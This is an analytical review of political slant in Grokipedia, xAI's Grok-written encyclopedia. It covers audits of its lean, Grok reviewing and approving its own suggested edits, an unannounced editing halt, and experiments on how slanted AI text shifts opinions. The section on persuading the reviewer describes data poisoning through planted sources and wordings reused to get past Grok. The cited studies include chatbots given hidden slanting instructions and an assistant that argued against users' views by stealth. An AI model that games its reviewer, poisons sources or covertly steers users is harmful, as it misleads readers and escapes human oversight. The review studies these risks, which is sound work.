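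The DeWine sentence shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. "Pro-life" is the anti-abortion movement's name for itself, so Grokipedia's opening is not a neutral description. But the sentence also says that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks of pregnancy, a detail that opponents of such laws often emphasise. To settle how much of the pattern is framing, people would have to label a sample of sentences by hand.

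LLM judges can take a whole article into account, but the four in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* had very different standards. Claude found bias in 85 percent of Grokipedia's articles and DeepSeek in 16 percent. All four gave the same rating to only 14 percent of the articles. The headline figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which models were on the panel. The direction of the difference between the two encyclopedias is more reliable, because every judge agreed on it.

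Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 94 percent of the ratings kept the same direction. More seriously, they did not compare the ratings with those of human readers. Most leading models also lean left in other tests, so the models used as judges could have detected a slant to the right more readily than one to the left.

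Wikipedia is a convenient comparison but not a neutral one. Some research finds that it leans slightly left, so an article to the right of Wikipedia's might be biased or might be fairer. Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's entry on him, but he also complained that his Wikipedia article contained no criticism of his work, and he thought Grokipedia could add balance to articles that need it. Correcting a left lean might explain why conservatives move right, but it would not explain why the most liberal politicians move left.

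### Four possible causes

The lean could come from the owner's instructions, from latent bias in Grok, from the sources it uses, or from a tendency to write about politicians as their supporters would. These causes could act together, but each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

If xAI had told Grok to correct a left-wing slant, we would expect entries to move right in general, especially on subjects that Musk complains about. Some of the evidence fits. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States defines the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major outlets, which is close to Musk's own complaint. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93 percent of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics lacked the notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, compared with 44 percent of articles across the site, so Grok had apparently been freer to rewrite the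 controversial ones.

Yasseri and Mohammadi suggest that the rightward shift in contested articles may reflect a deliberate decision by Grokipedia's creators, though they say they cannot test this without the prompts. The shift is weak evidence of intent, because articles that Grok copies cannot shift, so any lean, deliberate or not, will appear only in those it rewrites.

The choice of articles to rewrite need not have been political either. According to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, the strongest predictor of rewriting was the number of references in the Wikipedia article. Articles with recent disputes between editors were also more likely to be rewritten, while popular articles were less likely to be, after controlling for the other factors.

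The leftward shift of liberal politicians is hard to explain by an instruction to favour conservatives. But Koch and Posztos also estimated a shift of 0.067 to the right for a politician at the exact centre of the voting scale, which may be a trace of such an instruction. A general push to the right, added to the exaggeration, would produce this kind of offset. However, few politicians in the sample are near the centre, so the estimate depends on drawing a straight line between the two parties.

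**Latent bias.** A latent lean should appear in anything Grok writes about politics, including biographies written without Grokipedia's instructions. Findings on Grok's politics conflict. Yasseri cites a test of 2,500 political questions in which Grok came out left of centre, but closer to neutral than three other leading models. Vlahos and colleagues cite one study that places Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. xAI has changed Grok often enough that all of these findings could have been accurate at the time.

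A left-leaning Grok could produce an encyclopedia to the right of Wikipedia without any instruction from Musk, as long as it leaned less to the left than Wikipedia's editors do. That would fit the finding by Eibl and colleagues that both sites lean left on most subjects, but Grokipedia less so.

The obvious test is to have Grok write the same biographies without xAI's encyclopedia prompts, and to have other companies' models write them too. Koch and Posztos say they do not know whether other models would exaggerate politicians' views in the same way. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedias written by language models, comes closest to this test. It had three models write entries as a left-leaning, conservative or neutral author. On US civil rights, the left-leaning author gave more prominence to progressive figures, and the conservative author to established institutional figures. A short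 instruction can therefore change an encyclopedia's framing, but this does not show whether xAI gave Grok such an instruction.

**The choice of sources.** Grok seems to search for sources as it writes, since *LLMpedia* found a Grokipedia article published with leftover text from the model's search tool. The search results may cause the lean, and the rightward shift in sources that Yasseri and Mohammadi measured is consistent with this explanation. If it is correct, the articles whose sources moved furthest right should also be the ones whose wording moved furthest right.

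Slanted material can also get in by accident, because a user's leading question to Grok can end up shaping an entry. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a public conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to shared Grok conversations.

None of the audits checked, pair by pair, whether the wording leans the same way as the sources. For future work, Mehdizadeh and colleagues propose a related comparison between changes in wording and changes in the types of source. Even a close match would not show whether the operator had picked the sources or Grok had used whatever its searches returned.

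**The supporters' voice.** Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. Much of the training text about DeWine's record on abortion presumably comes from people who admire it, and the model may reproduce their wording. This would move articles about liberals to the left and articles about conservatives to the right without anyone intending it. This explanation accounts for the steeper slope better than the other three do.

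This explanation fits Democrats less well than Republicans. Supporters of Democrats should make their biographies sound more liberal, but conservative-sounding sentences increased as much as liberal-sounding ones. Some of that may come from moderate Democrats. In the ratings that Vlahos and colleagues collected, the average politician came across more favourably on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.165 points, but the advantage shrank by 0.226 for each step to the left on economics. A politician one step left of average, and otherwise typical, would therefore come across slightly worse on Grokipedia, which we would not expect from a supporter. However, only 75 of the politicians were American, and Grok may treat politicians in other countries differently.

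Some individual entries also describe their subjects more as an opponent would than as a supporter would. Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Triedman and Mantzarlis picked this entry because it differed sharply from Wikipedia's, so it may not be typical.

Most plausibly, more than one cause is at work. Writing in the supporters' voice, or paying more attention to policy positions, could explain why Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' views. Something else seems to tilt it to the right, and we cannot tell from the audits whether that is an instruction, the model, its sources, or the use of Wikipedia as the baseline.

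### Candidates whom Musk's committee supported

Musk's political committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 campaigns. If he were using Grokipedia to help particular candidates, their biographies should have moved further right than those of similar Republicans.

Koch and Posztos tested this with 27 Republicans in races where America PAC had spent at least $100,000. They compared them with 31 Republicans in races that had attracted at least $1 million from other outside groups but no comparable spending by America PAC. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second. Chance could easily produce this difference of 0.016 (95 percent confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072). Grokipedia also edited the articles on the first group no more often during the campaign.

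This rules out a large favour. Even the top of the interval, 0.072, is half of the 0.144 by which Grokipedia shifts other Republicans. The test could have missed a smaller favour because it included only 58 people.

The test also cannot detect a slant that favors all conservatives equally. If Musk had told xAI to present all conservatives more sympathetically, both groups of Republicans would have moved right by the same amount, and the difference between them would still have been about zero. The result is therefore evidence against helping chosen candidates, but not against a broader influence of Musk's views. A rightward shift also does not necessarily help a candidate, because a biography that makes a candidate sound more conservative could lose the candidate votes in a close race.

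### Entries on Musk and his interests

Press reviews looked for the owner's influence in places the audits of politicians did not cover. According to Yasseri and Mohammadi, early reviews in The Verge, Wired, The Washington Post and TIME found that Grokipedia copied or paraphrased many Wikipedia articles while selectively emphasising Musk's personal and political narratives. A year after the launch, Adair noticed that the homepage always seemed to feature the article on Musk. The homepage is a clearer case than the wording of an entry because its content depends on how the operator designed the site, though an automatic ranking by popularity might have put Musk at the top.

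Two days after the launch, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia, its main competitor, praised that site's "unprecedented scale" but also mentioned "systemic ideological biases", particularly a left-leaning slant in political coverage. Many critics of Wikipedia say the same, so the criticism could have come from ordinary sources, but Musk also used it to justify starting Grokipedia.

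Some entries repeat Musk's positions on other people. Triedman and Mantzarlis point to the article on Keir Starmer, the British politician and former head of the Crown Prosecution Service. The article says his time there drew criticism for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases, an accusation Musk had publicly made against him. Others made it too, and one entry cannot establish where Grok got it.

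Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted 186 citations of Musk's X account in Grokipedia, compared with 49 in Wikipedia. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations overall, so we might have expected about 98. Musk's posts are therefore overrepresented, but Grokipedia cited X about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia did, and his account made up less than half a percent of that difference.

Readers may also have affected how Grokipedia treats Musk. During its first month, 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*. The pages on Musk and his companies were among those that attracted the most of these contributors. Some were probably admirers of Musk, so a flattering sentence could have come from one of them rather than from xAI.

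Striking examples do not show how common such sentences are, and reviewers tend to look for the worst cases. None of the audits compared entries on Musk's companies with entries on their competitors. Comparing scores for the Tesla and Ford articles, or for the SpaceX and Blue Origin articles, would test for self-interest more directly than any study of politicians.

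## Who decides what gets changed in an encyclopedia run by its own model?

Grok approves or rejects every suggested change to Grokipedia, and by early 2026 it was also making most of the suggestions. xAI controls Grok. A flattering sentence in Musk's entry could have come from xAI's instructions, Grok's own tendencies or an admirer's suggestion. To tell which, we would need to know who proposed the change, who approved it and what it replaced. In 2026 the encyclopedia also went through a mass rewrite, a five-month freeze and a restart.

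### One disputed edit on two sites

Suppose the hostile entry on Dana Orrell appears on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, and a reader wants to add that the auditor found no sign she gained from the road contract.

On Wikipedia, the reader types the sentence into the article with a footnote and saves it. On most articles the change goes live at once. An editor who thinks it is too favorable to Orrell can undo it, and the two are supposed to discuss it on the article's discussion page. If they can't agree, either can open a "request for comment", which invites other editors to give their views. Administrators can block people who keep undoing each other's work, but they have no extra say over the wording. The last resort is an elected Arbitration Committee, which mostly rules on editors' conduct and leaves the content to discussion. Anyone can read the discussion years later and compare every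 saved version of the article.

On Grokipedia, a reader registers, highlights a passage and clicks "Suggest Edit". Robert Hart of The Verge (2025) describes a form that asks for a summary of the change, with optional new text and sources. The suggestion is queued as "in review" until Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected" and gives a reason. An approved suggestion should end up as "implemented". Other readers have no vote. DiResta noted soon after the launch that the site had no discussion pages, so a reader who disagrees with Grok has nowhere to gather support and can only submit the suggestion to Grok again.

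Grok is much faster than Wikipedia's editors, though. In Grokipedia's first months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, while a Wikipedia dispute can last for weeks. A reader with a good source and a receptive reviewer would be better off on Grokipedia.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia also keep different records of changes. When Grokipedia launched, readers could not see what edits it had made, as PolitiFact pointed out. The site later added a public log of suggestions to each article. But according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, outsiders cannot directly track Grokipedia's edits and editors over time because it does not use MediaWiki, the software that stores Wikipedia's page histories. Readers can also learn little from the log about text that changes without a suggestion, as in a rewrite of the whole site.

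### Grok's suggestions to itself

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected edits from Grokipedia's public feed between October 2025 and January 2026. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026). Grok's suggestions to itself jumped in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of people's. At those rates, Grok would have both proposed and approved roughly three in four accepted changes.

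So Grok does not automatically approve its own suggestions. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a reviewer can reject a third of all suggestions as trivial or badly sourced and still miss every one whose slant it shares. The graders tested by Kim and colleagues similarly overlooked errors they shared.

DiResta and Robertson later counted suggestions over a longer period and found that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8 percent of them. This is lower than the Tow Center's figure, probably because the longer period includes the first weeks, when people made most of the suggestions, and several months in which Grok made none.

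The subjects of Grok's suggestions may matter as much as the verdicts. According to CJR, they seem to come from trending topics and the day's news on X. If so, a social network that Musk also owns helps determine which entries get attention and which events they mention.

Two of the Tow Center's examples are politically sensitive. In one, Grok suggested adding to the entry on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, citing his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". It then rejected the addition on the grounds that it would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". Many human editors would have made the same decision. The rejection would amount to slant only if Grok kept such quarrels out of entries on one party's politicians and allowed them in entries on the other's, and one case is not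 enough to establish that.

The other example concerns the entry on Musk, the owner. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding that the files had never mentioned Musk, though they had mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. The error favours Musk, but Grok may have picked it up from his defenders on X, so it does not show that anyone at xAI asked for it.

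Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". That is a fair description of its ownership, but CJR adds that it is unclear how much Musk can affect Grok's decisions, and acceptance rates are not enough to determine this.

### Rewritten, frozen and reopened

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an edit that was dull and easy to verify, saying that SpaceX, which operates the encyclopedia, had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion got stuck too, as did the same suggestion from other users.

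Grokipedia does not publish a list of popular articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a user types. To find out how widespread the problem was, they entered the 10,000 most common title words and got more than 300,000 articles. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. Grok had neither accepted nor rejected any of them in the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, it approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they came in, and decided nothing after that.

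By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still sending in about 216 a week. At that rate, only about 3,100 would have arrived since the halt, so most of the backlog must be older or come from articles the weekly figure leaves out.

Grok might still have been editing articles out of sight while the queue was stuck, so DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April. They found no change to the text of any of them. If even 1 percent of all articles had changed, a random sample of that size would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one that had. Archived articles are not a random sample, but they are probably more prominent than most, and so more likely to need updating.

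The archives also show that the log now labels as "rejected" some suggestions that Grok had accepted. Each suggestion points to the passage that the user highlighted. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have replaced many of those passages, and the software then changed the labels, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's saved data list ten approved suggestions for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include what they proposed.

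This looks like a software fault. It makes acceptance rates calculated from today's log too low, and it makes it harder to trace a slanted sentence to the person who suggested it or to show that Grok approved it.

| 2026 | What changed | How outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January to early March | The public feed of edits stopped working | Archived copies of the page from 12 January and 5 March |
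| 14 March | A mass rewrite | Comparison with the Tow Center's saved data |
| March to mid-April | Grok stopped suggesting edits, in stages | Logs of individual articles |
| About 24 April | Grok stopped deciding on suggestions, and articles stopped changing | The same logs, and archived copies of articles |
| Late September | Edits resumed | Updated entries and press reports |
| 30 September | Version 0.3 | The new design |

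The company had announced nothing, so DiResta and Robertson had to check their work in several ways. In *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), a podcast recorded the day after they published, DiResta said she had also asked staff at the Wayback Machine, the web archive the pair had used, and the staff saw the same thing. The only explanation she had found was in Grok's replies to users on X, which said that edits had stopped while the model was being reworked. She suspected the replies were repeating news coverage of her own findings.

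Her main complaint was that the company never announced the halt. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Sanger, told Lawfare's podcast that the site's editors also look at how transparent a source is when it gets something wrong.

According to Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, Grok was working again by the end of September, when it rechecked the entries on Barack Obama and Musk. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) found that the encyclopedia now listed the actor Sam Neill as dead and Andy Burnham as Prime Minister instead of Mayor of Greater Manchester. Less prominent entries still had many errors.

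Version 0.3 added lists of featured articles, popular articles and the latest edits to the homepage. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reports that the redesigned page of live edits shows more changes at once. Some of what disappeared in the winter is therefore back, and papers that call Grokipedia frozen based on the August findings are out of date.

### Central control without a political motive

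These events show how much depends on one operator. On Wikipedia, nobody could rewrite millions of articles in a day without leaving a saved copy of each earlier version. The Wikimedia Foundation could presumably switch off editing, but thousands of people would notice within minutes, and they could continue elsewhere with a copy of the site. Grokipedia's contributors had to share what they knew on Reddit and X. One of them wrote in mid-June that the queue had been stuck for more than 50 days, and that someone he took to be an xAI employee had acknowledged the complaint but could not tell him more.

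None of this points to a political motive, since the halt affected the largest political entries of both parties as well as a second-division football club. A surge of poor suggestions does not explain it either. Before April, Grok had accepted 76.5 percent of suggestions tagged as updates to information, which made up 97 percent of all submissions. The tag does not indicate whether a suggestion was true or fair. Grok's own suggestions also tapered off weeks before the decisions stopped, which looks more like a project being wound down or rebuilt than a reaction to any particular article.

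The March rewrite does not seem to have had a political effect either, since it barely changed the lean that Koch and Posztos measured in politicians' biographies.

A halt can still affect people unequally. It preserves any existing slant and favours anyone whose bad news arrives after the cut-off. For most of the five months before the last week of September, candidates in the November midterm elections could not get errors in their entries corrected, and their opponents could not get new scandals added. An operator who wanted to favour some people over others would have to freeze only selected entries, and the logs would show changes to some articles but not others. DiResta and Robertson looked for that pattern and did not find it.

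### Persuading the reviewer

Outsiders, as well as the operator, can try to steer Grokipedia by getting Grok to accept slanted text. DiResta and Robertson report that the Tow Center's logs contain attempts to bias entries politically, alongside genuine corrections, spam and vandalism. Nobody has published how many of the attempts at political bias succeeded.

People who suggest edits to Grokipedia are drawn to contested subjects. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* compared 845 articles that had received at least two edits on each site in the first month. Wikipedia's contributors concentrated on news events, such as the death of Dick Cheney, while Grokipedia's preferred long-running topics, including Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. Many Grokipedia contributors may have come to correct what they saw as bias in Wikipedia or Grok.

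Just 13 users made 42.6 percent of all human requests in DiResta and Robertson's data, or nearly 40,000, and the busiest submitted more than 8,000 across 4,000 articles. If Grok accepted these at the usual rate of about 70 percent, those 13 people got about 28,000 changes into the encyclopedia. DiResta describes such users as diehard contributors on a range of topics, much like Wikipedia's, and nothing suggests that they share a political aim. But a group that did would need very few members, and it would only have to get its requests past Grok, whereas the nationalists who ran Croatian Wikipedia had to overcome other editors.

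Getting Grok to change an article takes some skill, and an article's subject who has the facts may have less success than someone who knows what the form requires. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the New York Times reporter Savage (2026) complained that his entry was full of disinformation, which he blamed on a mandate to present a conservative viewpoint. Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026) describes how a Wikipedia editor named Belmont, who had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia, tried to help. She asked Grok to read his blog post, confirm that he was right and correct the article. Grok responded that she had given "no specific proposed changes to the text in the targeted section".

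A persuasive suggestion also needs a source, and a determined outsider can fabricate one. DiResta uses the term "data poisoning" for planting material on the open web that an AI system will treat as reputable. She says Russia and Iran already do this with content farms, websites that publish articles in bulk, but she doesn't name any Grokipedia entry that either country has changed.

Grok can also give wrong answers based on real evidence. During the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a screenshot of the Associated Press's vote count, taken halfway through an update, made it look as if the candidate Spencer Pratt had gained no votes from a large batch of ballots. Users asked Grok on X whether this was true, and for a while it answered yes, apparently because the screenshot was genuine. It changed its answer after the Associated Press and others explained what had happened. An encyclopedia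 entry that relied on the screenshot would have misled readers even though its source was authentic.

A single reviewer makes such tricks easier to reuse. A wording that Grok accepts in one mayor's entry will probably work in the next 50, whereas 50 Wikipedia articles have different people watching them. The operator can block the trick across all those entries by changing Grok's instructions, if it notices and wants to.

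The operator may also benefit from contributors who persuade Grok to make changes. If Grok's reviewing instructions gave more weight to conservative outlets than to liberal ones, conservative contributors would win more of their disputes, and thousands of suggestions that xAI never wrote would gradually move the encyclopedia to the right. A researcher could test for this by submitting matched, equally well-sourced suggestions about politicians of each party and comparing Grok's decisions. Acceptance rates published so far do not separate suggestions by the side they favour.

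## Does slanted reference text change what readers think?

A slant can get into Grokipedia through xAI, Grok or a persistent contributor, but it does little harm unless it changes what readers think. Experiments suggest that slanted text usually shifts opinions slightly, at least for the few minutes that most researchers measure. It is much less clear whether the shifts last or add up over many articles.

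Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether Grokipedia changes what its readers think. Research on the site has mostly compared its text with Wikipedia's, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* notes. The evidence comes from studies of historical summaries, policy arguments, search pages and chatbots, some of which resemble an encyclopedia much more than others.

### Four versions of the same history

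The closest experiment is reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of two little-known events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work. The other was the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for university courses on the histories of ethnic minorities.

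The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of both summaries. The first came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher, so any lean would be latent bias. For the other two, they introduced prompted bias by first giving the model a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions, which made it write from that outlook.

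After each summary, participants answered questions about related present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether a curriculum should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
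| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, which was about 0.7 points here. If the versions had no effect, a randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia version half the time. With an effect size of 0.14, that would rise to about 54 percent of the time, and with 0.28, to about 58 percent. These shifts are small, and readers' opinions depended far more on who they were than on which version they read.

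An operator would care more about the 0.31-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions (an effect size of roughly 0.4), because the same model wrote both and only the instructions differed. The comparisons with Wikipedia isolate the effect of framing less well, because a model's text also differs from Wikipedia's in style.

The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, whom it moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have worked against GPT-4o's own lean and produced weaker text. If the pattern holds more widely, an encyclopedia to the right of Wikipedia, as Grokipedia is on most measures, would mainly reinforce the views of readers who are already conservative.

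The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups, possibly because the groups were small. If each made up a third of the sample, about 160 people in each would have read each version, and an effect of 0.14 would be significant only about a quarter of the time. But Shu and colleagues also compared the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, and found moderate evidence of no effect in all three groups. If the effect is absent from every group, the average effect across them can't be real. So the experiment is decent evidence that prompted bias changes opinions, but weaker evidence that latent bias does.

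The two events may also have made an effect unusually easy to find. Karell told PsyPost (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed opinions, because people already hold firm views about them. If so, Donald Trump's entry should affect opinions less than Dana Orrell's, which for many readers would be the first thing they had read about her.

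The experiment may understate the effect in another respect, because it asked about strikes and curricula today, not about the strikers and students in the text. A reader of Orrell's entry would presumably form an opinion of Orrell first. People's answers can change much more when the question is about the text's own message. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), 24.4 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read a version by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and 47.4 percent of those who read the original. But those articles were written to persuade, and an encyclopedia entry with the same tone would seem much less neutral.

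### Slanted text can teach the facts well

The same team also tested what people remembered. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used the same two events and four versions, and asked three factual questions about each event. Readers of the default AI version answered more questions correctly than readers of the Wikipedia version, with an effect size of 0.48. A smaller experiment with 193 people found an effect of the same size when the human-written text was a blog post by experts.

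Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than those of the other two. So a slanted text can leave readers better informed while also shifting their opinions. Someone who had read the hostile entry on Orrell could get full marks in a quiz on the contract, the libraries and the turnout, and the quiz would not show that the entry had also influenced them.

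The gain in recall may not apply to Grokipedia. Karell and colleagues found that their AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia text and scored better on standard readability measures. Grokipedia's articles are longer and less readable than Wikipedia's (Dolan, 2026, *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*). Few people will finish a 6,500-word biography. For those who stop early, the choice of what to put first matters more than it did in the experiment, where the summaries were short and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on one.

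### How much is lost when the text cannot reply?

Most research on AI and persuasion uses chatbots, which can answer a user's objections. An encyclopedia entry can't, and every reader sees the same text. To apply the chatbot research to encyclopedias, we need to know how much of the persuasive effect depends on the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI-written text changes readers' political views, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some participants discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their mind, and others read a 200-word message that the model had written for the same purpose. The conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. On a 100-point scale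 of agreement, the difference was about 3 to 3.6 points, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points, or about two-thirds as much as the conversations did.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 gave each person a general message, a message tailored to that person, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Opinions shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points in every case, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. If a general message moved people by 3 points and conversation was 41 percent better, the difference would be only 1.2 points, so these results and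 those above could both be right.

Both teams also found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model personal information about the user never added more than 1 point. An encyclopedia therefore loses little persuasive power by showing everyone the same article.

Facts helped much more. The most effective of eight instructions, which told the model to give people facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. An encyclopedia entry consists almost entirely of checkable claims, so an operator who selected them with care would be following much the same approach as the most effective instruction. The comparison is limited because the chatbots used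 their facts to support an explicit conclusion. They also became less accurate as they became more persuasive, whereas an operator who sticks to true statements has fewer claims to choose from.

These messages and conversations were all openly persuasive. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a subtler influence on 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Each person used a chatbot that had a hidden liberal instruction, a hidden conservative instruction or neither. In one task they asked it about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81 percent began by asking what the subject was, much as they might look it up in an encyclopedia.

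Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal chatbot lowered support among members of both parties on subjects that conservatives usually favour, and the conservative chatbot raised it among Democrats. On subjects that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot lowered support among members of both parties, but the liberal one had no further effect because the neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left. That shift could reflect latent bias in the neutral chatbot, but Fisher and colleagues suggest that people's views on such obscure subjects don't follow party lines closely.

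In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Almost half the participants asked the chatbot what it thought of their budget. Readers can't do that with an encyclopedia, so the first task is the better guide to how slanted reference text affects them.

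Fisher and colleagues also found that the biased and neutral chatbots in the budget task used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but differed in framing. For example, the conservative chatbot emphasised safety and security, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and equality. An encyclopedia can do this too, because choosing what to emphasise requires no conversation.

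People who write with a biased model seem to be influenced more than people who only read. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested continuations that always favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side by about half a point on a five-point scale, even when they rejected the assistant's wording, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is more than twice the largest shift from Wikipedia in the history experiment.

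*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. People who write with such an assistant begin by evaluating its suggestions instead of working out what they want to say, yet they still feel in full control because they could change any word. Reading an entry involves less of this process, and Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments did. The half-point shift therefore probably overstates the effect on ordinary encyclopedia readers, though it may be about right for a student who writes an essay with an entry open.

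Opinions on familiar, divisive subjects can also change. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which written messages changed views on a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. This doesn't refute Karell's expectation about famous events, because those messages argued for a policy and the history summaries didn't. But it suggests that readers can still be influenced on subjects they know well, even though familiarity makes it harder.

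### Do small effects add up?

Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, said in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the effects were "modest but could compound" for people who often used chatbots to look things up. The experiment did not test this, since participants read two summaries in one sitting and answered right away.

A reader's opinion can keep moving only if each shift lasts until the next one. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained. Suppose a slanted entry has an effect of 0.14 and 40 percent of that survives each month. The opinion of someone who reads one such entry a month would have shifted by 0.14 after the first entry and 0.20 after the second, and would never shift by more than 0.14/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.23.

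This simple sum doesn't work for more frequent readers. If the shifts faded at the same steady rate, their total would level off at about 0.7 for someone who reads one entry a week and about 4.6 for someone who reads one a day. A shift of 4.6 would put the average participant in the history experiment beyond the end of the five-point scale. Later entries must therefore shift readers less than the first, and only an experiment can show how much less.

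Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to running one. They built a working AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

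In the third of the four weeks before the main test, the team ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant gave half of them a balanced view of social media and the other half a more positive one.

| What people were exposed to | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet arguments about basic income | 0.03 |
| The same, for people whose conversations gave an opening on the last day | 0.10 |
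| One slanted conversation about social media | 0.17 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.10 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

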